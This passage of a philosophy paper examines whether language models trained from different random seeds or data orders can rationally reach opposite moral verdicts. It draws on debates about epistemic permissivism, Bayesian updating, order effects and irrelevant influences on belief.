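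Let's assume for now that 0.7 is also the probability that breaking the promise is wrong. As before, the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth. A model that asserts "wrong" outright, with a credence of 1, has an expected penalty of 0.3, and a model that asserts "permissible" outright has one of 0.7. Averaged over the runs, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that reported 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, half as much. When a run asserts a single drawn answer, it loses the information about how divided the posterior was.

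A and B don't assert their answers outright, but they have the same problem. Their common standards support a credence of 0.7, and neither run has it. By the shared posterior, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a credence of 0.7, 0.25 for A's 0.9, and 0.57 for B's 0.1. Standards permissivism can't excuse A and B, because it excuses only differences that come from different standards. A permissivist who allows believers some leeway might forgive A, whose expected penalty is only 0.04 above the minimum, but B's is 0.36 above it.

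One could object that the 0.7 belongs to the training process and that neither finished model has access to it. Each model has only its own weights, and its own credence looks best when judged by that same credence. This might seem to meet Schoenfield's condition that believers regard their standards as a good guide to the truth, but anyone with a definite credence can meet it this way, even Thorstad's believer who takes her credences from a newspaper.

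We also assumed too much in treating the 0.7 as the probability that breaking the promise is wrong. The posterior is a distribution over functions that fit the training data. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, because the training labels are nearly always correct, and a function that fits them will probably get other digits right too. But a corpus contains only what people wrote, with no correct labels for moral questions. If 70% of the posterior is on functions that answer "wrong", we learn something about the text and the architecture, but the same text would produce the same 0.7 whether or not breaking the promise is wrong. To draw a moral conclusion, we would need a premise about how well people's writing tracks moral truth, and the training method doesn't supply one.

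Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) describes a related limit on the mathematical guarantees behind machine learning. A learning method chooses from a set of rules called a hypothesis class. If the class is suitable and there are enough examples, the method will very probably choose a rule that makes nearly as few errors as the best rule in the class. This holds whatever process generates the examples, but the best rule in the class may still be poor. The guarantee therefore justifies a method only relative to a class chosen beforehand. Sterkenburg accepts that no absolute justification is possible, and thinks we should ask how to proceed rationally from the assumptions we already have.

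Choosing a class is somewhat like having standards, which suggests that architecture is a better source of different standards than the seed. Two developers who train different architectures on the same corpus start from different assumptions. Mingard and colleagues found that adding an architectural component called max-pooling to an image network made its most accurate function noticeably more probable, both in the posterior and after training. Two models with different architectures could therefore have different priors, unlike A and B. But these priors would be preferences among functions, for example for simpler ones, and it is unclear what such a preference implies about promises. It might favour the rule "breaking a promise is wrong" over "breaking a promise to a living person is wrong", if the shorter rule is also simpler for a network to compute.

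### Standards that a model acquires in training

Even if the runs begin with the same standards, the finished models might have different ones. For example, A's model might give promises great weight in every dilemma and B's little. Each would then weigh evidence in new cases by its own standards, as people do with the standards they acquired from their upbringing.

We could test this by asking many runs about several dilemmas. Suppose 70% of runs answer "wrong" to each of two questions about promises. If each run had a settled view of promises, close to 70% would answer "wrong" both times. If the answers were independent accidents, 49% would (0.7 × 0.7).

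A network's errors on different images of handwritten digits seemed to be independent. Mingard and colleagues could accurately estimate how often a network would get several images wrong by multiplying the error rates for the individual images. The seed seems to have affected which few hard images a network got wrong without giving it a consistent pattern of errors. If moral verdicts behaved similarly, we couldn't use A's verdict about the dying friend to predict its verdict on the next broken promise, and it would be odd to say that the verdict came from A's standards. But dilemmas about promises have more in common with each other than pictures of digits do, so a seed might affect the verdicts on them together, though nobody has published a test of this.

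### Two believers, or one with two possible histories?

If the two models have the same standards as well as the same evidence, many permissivists won't defend both verdicts. They allow rational variation only between believers, and think a believer's evidence and standards together leave her just one rational attitude. Intrapersonal permissivists go further and hold that the same person, with the same evidence, may sometimes rationally take either of two attitudes.

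It is unclear which kind of variation A and B represent. They seem to be two believers, since they have separate weights, exist at the same time, and can both be asked the same question. But the developer might have trained only one model, with a random seed. There would then be one believer, whose credence of 0.9 could have been 0.1. Whether the developer also trained the other model seems irrelevant to whether this one is rational.

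One of Schoenfield's own examples suggests that we don't need to count believers. A woman who grew up in a religious community believes in God. She learns that if she had grown up elsewhere she would have rejected the arguments for God's existence and become an atheist on the same evidence. Schoenfield assumes, without arguing for it, that the woman would have been rational either way. Only one person is involved, but her standards differ between the two histories because each community would have taught her its own. A permissivist who rejects intrapersonal variation can therefore accept the example. What matters is whether the standards differ, and if A and B are two draws from one posterior, they don't. (Whether it should trouble her to learn that chance gave her these standards is a separate question.)

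Anyone who defends both draws has to accept what Jackson, in *Permissivist Evidentialism*, calls full underdetermination. On this view, more than one attitude can be rational even given every relevant fact about the believer's situation. Jackson thinks only evidence determines which attitudes are rational, so standards can't break a tie. In one of her cases, a juror must decide whether Steven committed a murder. An eyewitness, his DNA in the victim's car and bone fragments in his backyard count against him. But someone may have manipulated the witness, the police have a motive to frame him, and the victim fits the profile of people targeted by a serial killer who was in the area. Jackson thinks the juror may rationally believe that Steven is guilty, believe that he isn't, or suspend judgment.

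Critics reply that the juror's choice would then be arbitrary. Jackson accepts this but denies that it makes the belief irrational, just as someone rushing out of the door can reasonably grab either an orange or a banana. Critics object that choosing a belief is different from choosing a fruit, because beliefs aim at the truth and opposite beliefs can't both be true. Jackson answers that evidence is an imperfect guide, and that when it is complex and ambiguous, several responses can be equally good ways of seeking the truth. She adds that standards permissivists also face the charge of arbitrariness, since one can ask why a person has these standards and not others. Schoenfield concedes that permissivists can't give a reason for their standards that doesn't depend on those standards, but says that defenders of uniqueness can't either.

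Jackson's defence requires the permitted attitudes to be equally good guides to the truth. With a shared posterior of 0.7, they aren't. If the posterior were 0.5, the two outright verdicts would be equally good, each with an expected penalty of 0.5, but a credence of 0.5 would have a penalty of only 0.25. This is a numerical version of Feldman's view that people should suspend judgment when the evidence is balanced.

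Jackson writes mainly about belief, however, and there the result can differ. On the scale used for Kelly's argument, where a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −c, believing the claim and believing its negation are each worth (1 − c)/2 at a probability of 0.5. If c is less than 1, meaning that the believer values truths more than she minds errors, either belief is better than suspending judgment, and the two are exactly tied. But even a slight change in the probability breaks the tie, so on this account real cases of the kind Jackson describes would hardly ever occur.

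*In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) offers a way around this. It argues that the gap between the two kinds of permissivism is marginal, because one can turn a permissive case between people into a permissive case for one person. One of its arguments adapts the "small improvement" argument from rational choice theory. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal in value to her, a small rise in a lawyer's pay would settle the matter. If she still can't decide, the careers weren't equal, and neither was better than the other. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The paper holds that the virtues of theories can be incommensurable for one person, just as they can be between people. For example, someone might be torn between a simple theory and one that explains more, and remain torn after the simple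 one is made slightly simpler.

If the dying friend's claim and the strangers' needs are incommensurable in this way, a single reasoner might be free to reach either verdict in many cases, including ones where the considerations aren't perfectly balanced. But this defence works only if the shared evidence and standards don't support an exact probability, whether 0.5 or 0.7. It fits two models that reach opposite verdicts better than it fits A and B, which have exact credences of 0.9 and 0.1.

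## Can it be rational for the order of the data to decide a verdict?

Suppose that A and B start from the same random weights and train on the same examples, and only the order of the examples differs. The two-example calculation showed that order alone can change where training ends. Suppose the different order again leaves A's model with credence 0.9 that breaking the promise is wrong, and B's with 0.1. A permissivist can no longer explain the disagreement by different starting points.

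### Why order makes no difference to a Bayesian

Let H be the claim that breaking the promise is wrong, and let E and F be two documents. A believer conditionalizes first on E and then on F:

After E: P₁(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

After F: P₂(H) = P₁(H and F) / P₁(F) = P(H and E and F) / P(E and F)

E and F play the same part in the last expression, so swapping them doesn't change its value. This holds for any prior, and for a billion documents too. Titelbaum and Kopec note that subjective and objective Bayesians both work from a person's total evidence, so they agree that its order is irrelevant.

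### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

Conditionalization assumes that a believer becomes certain of her evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule in 1965 for experiences that only make a claim more or less likely. If an experience changes a person's credence in a claim G to x, her new credence in any other claim H should be

P′(H) = P(H | G) × x + P(H | not-G) × (1 − x)

Suppose G is the claim that the dying friend would have released her from the promise if he had known about the strangers. She gives breaking the promise a 0.2 probability of being wrong if G is true and 0.9 if G is false. A vague memory of something he once said raises her credence in G from 0.5 to 0.8, so her credence that breaking the promise is wrong becomes 0.34. A second vague memory then lowers her credence in G to 0.3, and her credence that breaking the promise is wrong rises to 0.69. If the two shifts had come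 in the opposite order, she would have ended with a credence of 0.8 in G and 0.34 that breaking the promise is wrong. The later shift always determines her final credences, because the rule takes the new credence in G as given, whatever the old one was.

In 1978, Hartry Field found a way to remove this dependence on order. In his version, as Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025), each experience multiplies the odds of G by a number β, which measures how strongly the experience favours G. The shift from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, and the shift from 0.8 to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/28. If the experience with β = 3/28 comes first, her credence in G falls from 0.5 to about 0.097, and the experience with β = 4 then raises it to 0.3. She ends at 0.3 either way, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

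Pettigrew and Weisberg apply the same mathematics to learning from other people's opinions. Their example is a reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then reads a columnist who puts the chance at 80%. If she splits the difference, she moves to 60%. If she multiplies her odds by the columnist's, she moves to about 73%. If a second columnist puts the chance at 20%, a reader who splits the difference each time ends at 40% if she reads the optimist first and at 55% if she reads the pessimist first. A reader who multiplies odds ends at 40% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among methods meeting four modest conditions, such as treating the two opinions symmetrically, only multiplying odds guarantees that order never matters when the reader adjusts her other opinions by Jeffrey's rule.

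### Are the experiences the same in both orders?

Lange (2000) defends Jeffrey's original rule in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* by arguing that reversing the two shifts in credence does not reverse the experiences that caused them. Field's numbers illustrate this. To move from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.3, a person needs experiences with strengths of 4 and 3/28. To move from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.8, she needs strengths of 3/7 and 28/3. Because her experiences differ in the two cases, it is no surprise that her final credences differ too.

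Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, thinks this doesn't work as a general defence. If Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are unlike the evidence ordinary conditionalization uses, presumably because a shift to a probability of 0.8 reflects the person's earlier opinion as well as the new experience. Cassell concludes that Jeffrey's rule is defective either because the order of its inputs matters or because they are the wrong kind of input.

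Jonathan Weisberg raised another difficulty in 2009. Many philosophers are holists, who think the force of an experience depends on what else a person believes. A scarf's red appearance is good evidence that it is red, but much weaker evidence for someone who thinks the lamp is red. Field's β belongs to the experience alone, so it can't vary with such beliefs. Jeffrey's rule also conflicts with holism. If someone considered the lamp's colour irrelevant to the scarf's before looking, the rule keeps it irrelevant afterwards, so learning later that the lamp was red can't lower their confidence that the scarf is red.

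Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, agrees that the problem is real and proposes a new rule that allows for holism and includes ordinary conditionalization as a special case. But Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, thinks there is no problem to solve, and Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, argues that the objection doesn't show that Jeffrey's rule can't handle cases like the lamp.

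Ordinary conditionalization can respect holism without making order matter, even though a person's other beliefs change as she learns, as long as she has credences about how things would look. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the scarf being red and 0.1 to the lamp being red, and a red lamp makes everything look red. If she first sees that the scarf looks red, her credence that it is red rises to about 0.91, then falls back to 0.5 when she learns that the lamp is red. If she learns about the lamp first, her credence stays at 0.5 when she sees the scarf. Seeing the scarf has a large effect in one order and none in the other, but her final credence is the same in both.

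### Training on the same documents in a different order

In training, too, the effect of an example depends on what came before, because the software calculates each change from the current weights. A good reader also interprets each document in light of what she has already read, so a defender might say that this dependence is sensible. But the scarf example shows that a good reader's responses must also balance out, so that the order of the documents doesn't change her final view. Nothing in ordinary training makes the effects of the examples balance out in this way.

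In the two-example calculation, the weight moved halfway towards each example, as the reader does when she splits the difference with a columnist. Steps in real training are much smaller, but they also move the weights from their current values towards fitting the current batch, and later steps can partly undo earlier ones.

Lange's reply doesn't carry over easily. He could say that the experiences differ because a shift in credence is only the result of an experience. Here we can compare the documents themselves, and by stipulation they are identical. (Real runs may be less tidy, since a new shuffle can also change where the software cuts the text into examples.)

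A defender could answer that the true input is the change a document makes to the weights. Those changes differ between the runs, so in this sense A and B had different experiences. But this reply is open to Cassell's objection, because the change depends partly on the earlier state of the network and so isn't just information from the document. To know whether the two runs received the same information, we should compare the documents, and on that comparison order has made a difference it shouldn't have.

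### Reasonable paths through the evidence

Podgorski argues in *Dynamic Permissivism* that order can rationally affect what someone believes, and his argument doesn't depend on priors or standards. He judges a person by how she considers a question, whereas most philosophers in this debate judge her by whether her beliefs at a given time fit her evidence at that time. On his principle, she may rationally form or reaffirm a belief by considering a question only if the evidence she takes into account supports that belief. But she doesn't have to reconsider a question whenever she learns something slightly relevant, because nobody has time to. When she does reconsider, she doesn't have to take all her evidence into account.

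Podgorski imagines two people who believe the same claim on the same evidence. One then receives a large body of evidence against it, all at once, and has to reconsider. The other receives the same evidence in tiny pieces, one a month for twenty years. Each month she reasonably thinks that such a small piece won't change her mind, so she never reconsiders. They end up with the same evidence and different beliefs, and Podgorski thinks both people are rational.

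Podgorski writes about belief, but we can use credences to show how large the effect could be. If each monthly piece of evidence lowers the odds of the claim by 1.8%, one piece would lower a credence of 0.9 only to about 0.898, so updating on it hardly seems worth the effort. All 240 pieces together would lower it to about 0.1. So a person who sensibly ignored each piece could end up as far from what her evidence supports as A's model is from B's.

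Another of his examples involves three pieces of evidence, E1, E2 and E3. None is important enough on its own to require someone to reconsider their beliefs, but any two together are. E1 and E2 together justify believing a claim, while E1 and E3 together justify believing its negation. Someone who gets E1 and E2 at once and E3 later will believe the claim, but someone who gets E1 and E3 at once and E2 later will deny it.

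This resembles training, because a shuffle determines which documents share a batch. But Podgorski excuses these people because they had good reason not to reconsider, and training involves no decision about whether to reconsider. The software changes the weights after every batch, even when the batch has little bearing on promises, and it never evaluates the corpus as a whole.

The defence also seems to fail once someone asks the models about the promise. The credences of 0.9 and 0.1 represent the views the models settle on when they consider the question afresh, so neither can be defended on the ground that it hasn't reconsidered. Podgorski presents his view's compatibility with the claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of attitudes, whoever has that evidence, as a strength. If that claim is true and both models take the same evidence into account, his principle allows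 at most one of the verdicts.

The models might still take different evidence into account. Podgorski describes two people who consider the same question and have the same subtle clue buried in memory. One happens to see a billboard that reminds her of the clue and the other doesn't, and they rationally reach different conclusions. Similarly, the order of training might make an argument about the needs of strangers come readily to B's model but not to A's, though both could recognise it.

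This is the most promising use of Podgorski's view, but it covers only verdicts that a model reaches without much thought. He holds that a person must look deeper into her evidence when the stakes are higher. A passing remark may be enough for believing that Joe was at a party, but not if a murder trial depends on where Joe was that night. Someone deciding what to do with a dead friend's savings would want the models to consider both sides carefully. If they did that and still answered 0.9 and 0.1, Podgorski's view wouldn't show that both were rational. He similarly concedes that his view explains disagreements among professional philosophers less well, because considering such questions is their job.

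### The limits of a bounded reasoner

A more general excuse for order dependence is that no real learner could do what conditionalization requires. It would need a probability for every document given every combination of the others, which is more numbers than anyone can store or compute. Pettigrew and Weisberg grant that conditionalizing can be very demanding even in ordinary cases, and that a person may lack the priors it needs. A learner that can't keep the whole corpus has to learn something from each document and then go on to the next. Some dependence on order may be acceptable in a method that such a learner can actually use.

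That is a good reason for a developer to train models this way, but a weaker reason for calling both of the resulting verdicts rational. A traveller may be wise to use a cheap map, but she should stop believing it about a road once she finds a lake there. Allowing believers some imprecision doesn't help either, because credences of 0.9 and 0.1 can't both be near the right one.

Limited resources also don't always make order effects unavoidable. The reader with two columnists finds multiplying odds about as easy as splitting the difference, and only splitting the difference makes the order matter. In training, smaller steps reduce the effect in simple cases but take more computation. No developer can train a language model by exact conditionalization, so some of the effect is probably unavoidable.

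Whether unavoidable errors are rational depends partly on what a theory of rationality is for. Podgorski notes that one tradition in formal epistemology describes ideal agents without human limits, and that its followers won't accept his view. For such agents, the order of the evidence should never matter. By a standard meant for agents with limits, a model might be blameless for a verdict that its evidence doesn't support. But a juror who convicts because the prosecution spoke last has still made a mistake, even if most jurors would have made it too.

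### When order is evidence

The order of the data sometimes ought to matter. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine an interviewer who consults two pundits, one of whom will be so insulted at going second that he loses his temper and adopts wild views. The order of the interviews then changes what he says. Order can also be informative when the statements stay the same. A suspect who admits he was in the house only after the police announce that they found his fingerprints there looks guiltier than one who admitted it before anyone mentioned fingerprints.

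These cases are consistent with conditionalization because the believer also learns the order of the statements. She conditionalizes on both the statements and their order, and different orders can have different likelihood ratios.

A random shuffle carries no information about whether breaking the promise is wrong. Ten documents can come in 3,628,800 orders, and a fair shuffle makes each equally likely whether breaking the promise is wrong or permissible. The likelihood ratio for any particular order is therefore 1, so learning the order should not change the odds. Order could matter if the developer had sorted the corpus by date and moral opinion had changed over the years. Later documents might then deserve more weight, for instance because they took account of earlier arguments. A shuffle removes that pattern, so giving extra weight to the documents a model happened to see last is unjustified.

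### Order compared with initial weights

In principle, a difference in the order of the data is harder to justify than a difference in initial weights. Permissivists who appeal to standards can accommodate differences that exist before any evidence comes in. Initial weights turned out to be a poor source of standards, but they were at least the right kind of candidate, since they come before the evidence and differ between the runs. The permissivists' view has no similar room for order. Schoenfield's standards allow only one attitude for each body of evidence. A and B now have the same evidence and the same initial weights, so any standards that came from those weights would give both models the same verdict.

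One could define standards more broadly, to include rules about the order of the documents. A model with a fixed rule that favours recent documents would then have the same standards in both runs and still reach different verdicts. But Schoenfield requires believers to regard their standards as a good guide to the truth, and someone who knows the documents were shuffled has no reason to think the last ones are a better guide than the rest.

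Intrapersonal permissivists, such as Jackson, can still defend letting the order decide. If the shared evidence permits both verdicts, something has to cause a model to settle on one, and the order of the documents is as acceptable a cause as any other. The order would then cause the verdict without being a reason for it, like whatever makes a hurried person grab an orange instead of a banana. On this view, order and initial weights are equally harmless, though the view still has difficulty explaining exact credences of 0.9 and 0.1.

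## Is a verdict undermined by knowing that chance chose it?

Suppose the evidence permits both verdicts about the promise, and the seed determined which one each model reached. Someone then tells run A's model that a different seed would have made it answer "permissible" on the same evidence. Its credence of 0.9 may have been rational until then, but it is less clear that the model can rationally keep it.

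People sometimes learn that chance shaped their own views. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, imagines Fred, whose parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal neighbourhood and a conservative one. Fred realises that in the other neighbourhood he would have come to quite different political views on essentially the same evidence. Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor irrelevant if it doesn't bear on the truth of what we believe, and she finds it disturbing that such factors guide our convictions about God and morality. A random seed is an unusually clear example, since it has nothing to do with promises or anything else in the corpus.

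### White's argument from the pills

White turned this discomfort into an argument in "Epistemic Permissiveness". Take a case in which the evidence permits both belief and disbelief. He asked what someone who wants the truth would gain there by weighing the evidence carefully, when she could just take a pill that induces one of the two beliefs. Applied to the promise, his argument has five steps:

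1. The evidence rationally permits the belief that breaking the promise is wrong, and also the belief that it is permissible.
2. So the evidence doesn't determine which of these beliefs a careful and rational person ends up with.
3. Something else must determine it, either blind chance or a factor that has no bearing on the promise.
4. A belief that depends on such a factor is no more likely to be true than a belief from a randomly chosen pill.
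5. So a person who knows all this has no better reason to trust her own belief than to trust the pill's, and she shouldn't keep it.

Step 3 holds for A and B, because the example makes the seed the only difference between the runs.

Step 2 is weaker than it sounds. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that weighing the evidence still helps determine what a person believes, because she would have believed something else if she had misapplied her own method. The corpus likewise helps determine a model's verdict. If every document had condemned breaking promises to the dying, both models would probably have answered "wrong". The seed makes a difference only because the corpus doesn't settle the question. White's argument therefore depends mostly on its last two steps.

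### Which case is most like a seed?

Schoenfield notes that White's pill could work in two ways. It could implant a belief without changing the person's standards, or it could give her different rational standards, so that she responds rationally to the evidence but reaches the opposite conclusion.

White also describes a case about graduate school, which Schoenfield retells with Oxford and Harvard. A student has no opinion on whether some sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean. She knows that both universities will give her the same arguments, and that she will rationally accept the idea if she goes to Oxford and rationally reject it if she goes to Harvard.

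| Case | What chance determines | Closest counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| A pill that implants a belief | The belief, but not the standards | A seed that changes the verdict on this promise but not the model's general view of promises |
| A pill that changes standards | The standards, and through them the belief | A seed that gives the model a settled view of promises |
| The choice of graduate school | New standards for someone who already had some | A seed for fine-tuning a model that has already been through pretraining |
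| Fred's neighbourhood | The standards a person grows up with | A pretraining seed |

A and B differ from the start of pretraining, so Fred's case is the closest. There was no earlier model whose standards the seed could have replaced. Schoenfield thinks timing matters, because a belief that someone acquires at graduate school may conflict, without her noticing, with standards she already had. Learning that the choice of school caused the belief therefore gives her some reason to suspect it is irrational. Her childhood beliefs are less likely to conflict with the rest of what she thinks, because they helped to form it. By this reasoning, a model should worry more about a fine-tuning seed than a pretraining seed.

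That comfort holds only if the model's views about promises fit together, and they may not. If its verdicts on different promises are independent accidents, as the errors on handwritten digits seemed to be, then the seed worked more like the pill that implants a single belief. Elga proposed a test, reported by Schoenfield, that counts a belief as rational only if the believer, setting aside her reasoning on the question, judges that the belief accords with her standards. A's model could pass if it also condemned broken promises in many similar dilemmas, and it would probably fail if it didn't. Schoenfield thinks the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding when to lower one's confidence.

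### Judging by one's own standards

Schoenfield rejects White's claim that the pill would do just as well as weighing the evidence. Part of having standards is regarding them as a good guide to the truth. A person will therefore avoid a pill that implants a belief, because the belief might conflict with her standards. She will also avoid a pill that changes her standards, because she now thinks the new ones are less likely to lead her to the truth. The two options may look equally good from a neutral position, but they don't look equally good to someone who already has standards.

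Her example is an atheist called Sally, who admits that theism is equally rational on the same evidence. If asked why she is an atheist, Sally can cite the existence of evil or the simplicity of a world without God. A's model could similarly cite the guilt people feel after breaking promises to the dead.

One might then ask why Sally trusts her own way of weighing these things. Schoenfield holds that nobody can independently justify their standards, but in a note she admits one difference between permissivists and defenders of uniqueness. A defender of uniqueness can suppose that she has a general capacity for rational judgment, see that it has worked well before, and infer that it is working now. A permissivist can't always do this, because several standards are rational, and if hers are the more accurate ones, that is "sheer luck". Schoenfield doesn't count this as an objection, because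 she regards it as part of what permissivists believe.

But it comes close to conceding White's point. Suppose A's model learns that half of all seeds produce an equally rational model with the opposite verdict. To keep its credence of 0.9, it has to think that its own seed was one of the lucky ones. Its only grounds are the considerations that persuaded it in the first place, and the other models have the same kind of grounds for thinking that they were lucky.

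Schoenfield's reply is also available only to models with their own standards. If A and B are both drawn from the same posterior, and that posterior supports a credence of 0.7, A's standards can't justify a credence of 0.9, whatever A learns about the seed.

### Judging from a neutral position

Sometimes learning about the cause of a belief plainly ought to lower our confidence. In one of Schoenfield's cases, a student solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a drug in her coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. Schoenfield considers two principles that would explain why the student should be less sure of her answer. Both ask her to set aside her reasoning about the problem and consider how likely it was to go wrong:

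- *Rational Independence.* She should greatly lower her confidence if she then thinks there is a significant chance that her belief is irrational.
- *Truth Independence.* She should greatly lower her confidence if she then thinks there is a significant chance that her belief is false.

The two principles have the same implication for the drug, but their implications for the seed can differ. If the evidence permits both verdicts, every seed that leads to one of them leads to a rational verdict, so Rational Independence gives A's model no reason to lower its confidence. Truth Independence does give it a reason, because without its own reasoning about the promise, the model has no basis for favoring either verdict, and it has evidence that the seed could have led it to the other one.

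Schoenfield rejects Truth Independence because it would rule out every permissive case that the person involved knows to be permissive. She imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, thinks through the arguments about God and comes to believe that God exists. No community, drug or coin has influenced him, but he knows that disbelief would have been equally rational. If he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no reason to expect that he would pick the true option. Truth Independence would therefore require him to give up his belief, even though no irrelevant factor caused it.

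This shows that a permissivist shouldn't accept Truth Independence, but not that the principle is false. Someone who finds it plausible that our beliefs should look likely to be true from a neutral position could conclude that nobody can rationally hold a belief in a case they know to be permissive.

Rational Independence isn't fully reassuring either, because a model can't be certain that its case is permissive. Suppose half of all seeds lead to each verdict, and A's model is 50% sure that the evidence permits both. If the evidence doesn't permit both, at most one verdict is rational, so at least half of the seeds lead to an irrational one. The chance that A's verdict is irrational is then at least 25%, which is presumably significant. If the model were 90% sure, this minimum would be only 5%. So before A's model can dismiss the news about its seed, it needs good reason to think that the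 evidence permits both verdicts, which is the point in dispute.

The person who chooses the seed is in a different position. Suppose a developer can repeat training runs exactly, and knows from an earlier run that seed 7 produces a model that answers "wrong". It would be absurd for her to become confident that breaking the promise is wrong just because she has decided to use seed 7. The same problem arises for White's graduate student. If we know we will rationally hold a view once we are better informed, it usually makes sense to adopt it now. But as Schoenfield says, it would be crazy for the student to adopt a view as soon as she picks a university, even though she knows she will rationally hold it after more study.

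Schoenfield replies that a permissivist should defer only to a better-informed person who has the same standards. An atheist may accept that the local priest knows far more about the Bible and still not defer to him about miracles, because the two weigh the evidence differently. By the same reasoning, the developer shouldn't defer to the future model unless it will weigh promises as she does. Schoenfield therefore advises refusing the pill, but not worrying if you discover you have already taken one.

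A trained model is like someone who has already taken the pill, so knowing that chance chose its verdict need not undermine it. A user who asks the model about the dying friend's savings is still deciding whether to adopt that verdict. On Schoenfield's view, the model could be entitled to its 0.9 while the user had no reason to move towards it.

### A jar of mostly reliable standards

Titelbaum and Kopec think Schoenfield has granted White too much. White expects rational people to split about evenly in a permissive case, so that only about half reach the truth. Schechter, in a reply to Elga, makes a similar assumption, that standards acquired arbitrarily are unlikely to be reliable. But a question can have two rational answers without equal numbers of people reaching each. Titelbaum and Kopec compare White's inference to learning that a bin holds at least one red and one green jellybean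 and concluding that a random bean is equally likely to be either. If nearly all the beans are red, a random one is probably red. Similarly, if most rational standards are reliable, standards that someone got by chance are probably reliable, and learning that chance was involved is no reason to doubt them.

White found it mysterious how rational people could reliably reach the truth if the evidence doesn't determine what to conclude. He thought some feature of the evidence would have to be linked to the truth without people being able to recognise it, because if they could recognise it, it would be unreasonable to go against it. Titelbaum and Kopec answer with the example of climate science groups that work with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The groups use different methods of analysis and often make different predictions, but each seems generally reliable. Each looks for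 features of the data that it can recognise, such as whether the data pass a particular statistical test.

A and B could fit this description. A's model gives most weight to people's guilt, B's gives most weight to the arguments about strangers' needs, and both have access to all of this material. But climate scientists can test their methods against held-back data, and nobody has comparable data on whether guilt or argument is the better guide to right and wrong.

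A model can also be reliable in general without being reliable on a particular question. Suppose 100 runs each judge ten moral questions. Every run is right on eight of them, and the runs split evenly on the other two, with half right on each. Their average reliability is 90%. A model that knows only this figure can reasonably be 90% confident in its verdict on one of the ten, picked at random. If it then learns that the runs split evenly on that question, the 90% no longer applies, because half of the runs are right about it and nothing outside the model's own reasoning suggests that it belongs to that half.

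So the reply about the jellybeans works as long as a model knows only that some other seed would have reversed its verdict. If it learns that the seeds divide equally, it is in the position White described. For people, we can only guess how rational opinion would divide if their upbringing were rerun many times. For models, a developer with enough money could find out by training many runs on the same corpus and counting the verdicts. The developer couldn't tell from the count which verdict is true. If 70 runs in 100 answered "wrong", either 70% or 30% of the runs would be accurate.

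### Could anyone show that most seeds are reliable?

Without an agreed answer key for moral questions, it is hard to tell whether most training runs reach the right verdicts. Counting the disagreements between runs gives only a minimum number of errors. Two runs that disagree on only 4 questions in 100 might both be wrong on the other 96. A high rate of agreement might mean only that the runs absorbed the same prejudices from their shared corpus.

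Researchers could reject a seed that fails on questions almost everyone agrees about, such as whether it is wrong to torture animals for fun. But if nearly all seeds get these right, Schoenfield's admission about luck makes it doubtful whether we can infer that most are also reliable about harder questions like the promise. On her view, when several sets of standards are rational, no rational capacity explains why someone has the accurate one, so success in one area needn't carry over to another. All reasonable standards also agree on the easy questions, so answers to them can't show which standards are better where reasonable standards diverge.

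Titelbaum and Kopec suggest that evolution and culture explain why most people's methods work well on everyday questions. The human visual system, for example, seems to assume that light comes from above, which is usually true and so would help a creature that assumed it. This explanation is much weaker for morality. Evolution may favour moral opinions that help a group survive, and training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, but neither directly rewards being right about promises to the dead.

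A permissivist can say that nobody needs to show any of this. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that epistemologists have long disagreed about whether a person must know that a method is reliable before it can give her justified beliefs. Perhaps the method only has to be reliable, or perhaps people may trust their methods until they find evidence against them. On either view, learning that chance supplied a method doesn't undermine the belief unless there is also reason to think that most of the methods chance could have supplied are unreliable.

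If this is right, A's model may keep its verdict when it is told about the seed, provided that most seeds lead to reliable moral judgment or that nothing suggests otherwise. This is a modest defence, because nobody can check that condition and the defence gives someone deciding what to do with the savings no independent reason to rely on the model.

### Luck in evidence and luck in standards

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) sees nothing wrong with another kind of luck, being lucky to get evidence. He describes learning that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 by opening a book at random and reading where his finger landed. Schechter's definition of an irrelevant factor makes the same exception, since it covers only factors that affect neither the truth of a claim nor whether a person has evidence for it.

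One reason the book seems harmless is that a cause can also supply a reason. White, for example, believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both helps to cause the belief and justifies it. The printed date does the same for his belief about Hume. A seed helps to cause a verdict but isn't a reason for it, so nobody could defend the verdict by citing the number 7.

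Another reason is that if White's finger had landed on a different line, he would have read something else that was probably true and had no firm opinion about when Hume was born. He wouldn't have read that Hume was born in 1750. The seed, however, determined which of two opposite answers the model gave to the same question.

But luck in evidence can also lead to opposite answers. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between two training corpora, one from a society that takes promises to the dead very seriously and one from a society that doesn't. Each corpus supports a different verdict, and a defender of uniqueness could call a model rational for following whichever one it got. If the model learned about the coin, it should surely be as worried as A's model is about the seed. White's book is reassuring because nearly everything in it is true, not simply because chance supplied evidence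 instead of standards.

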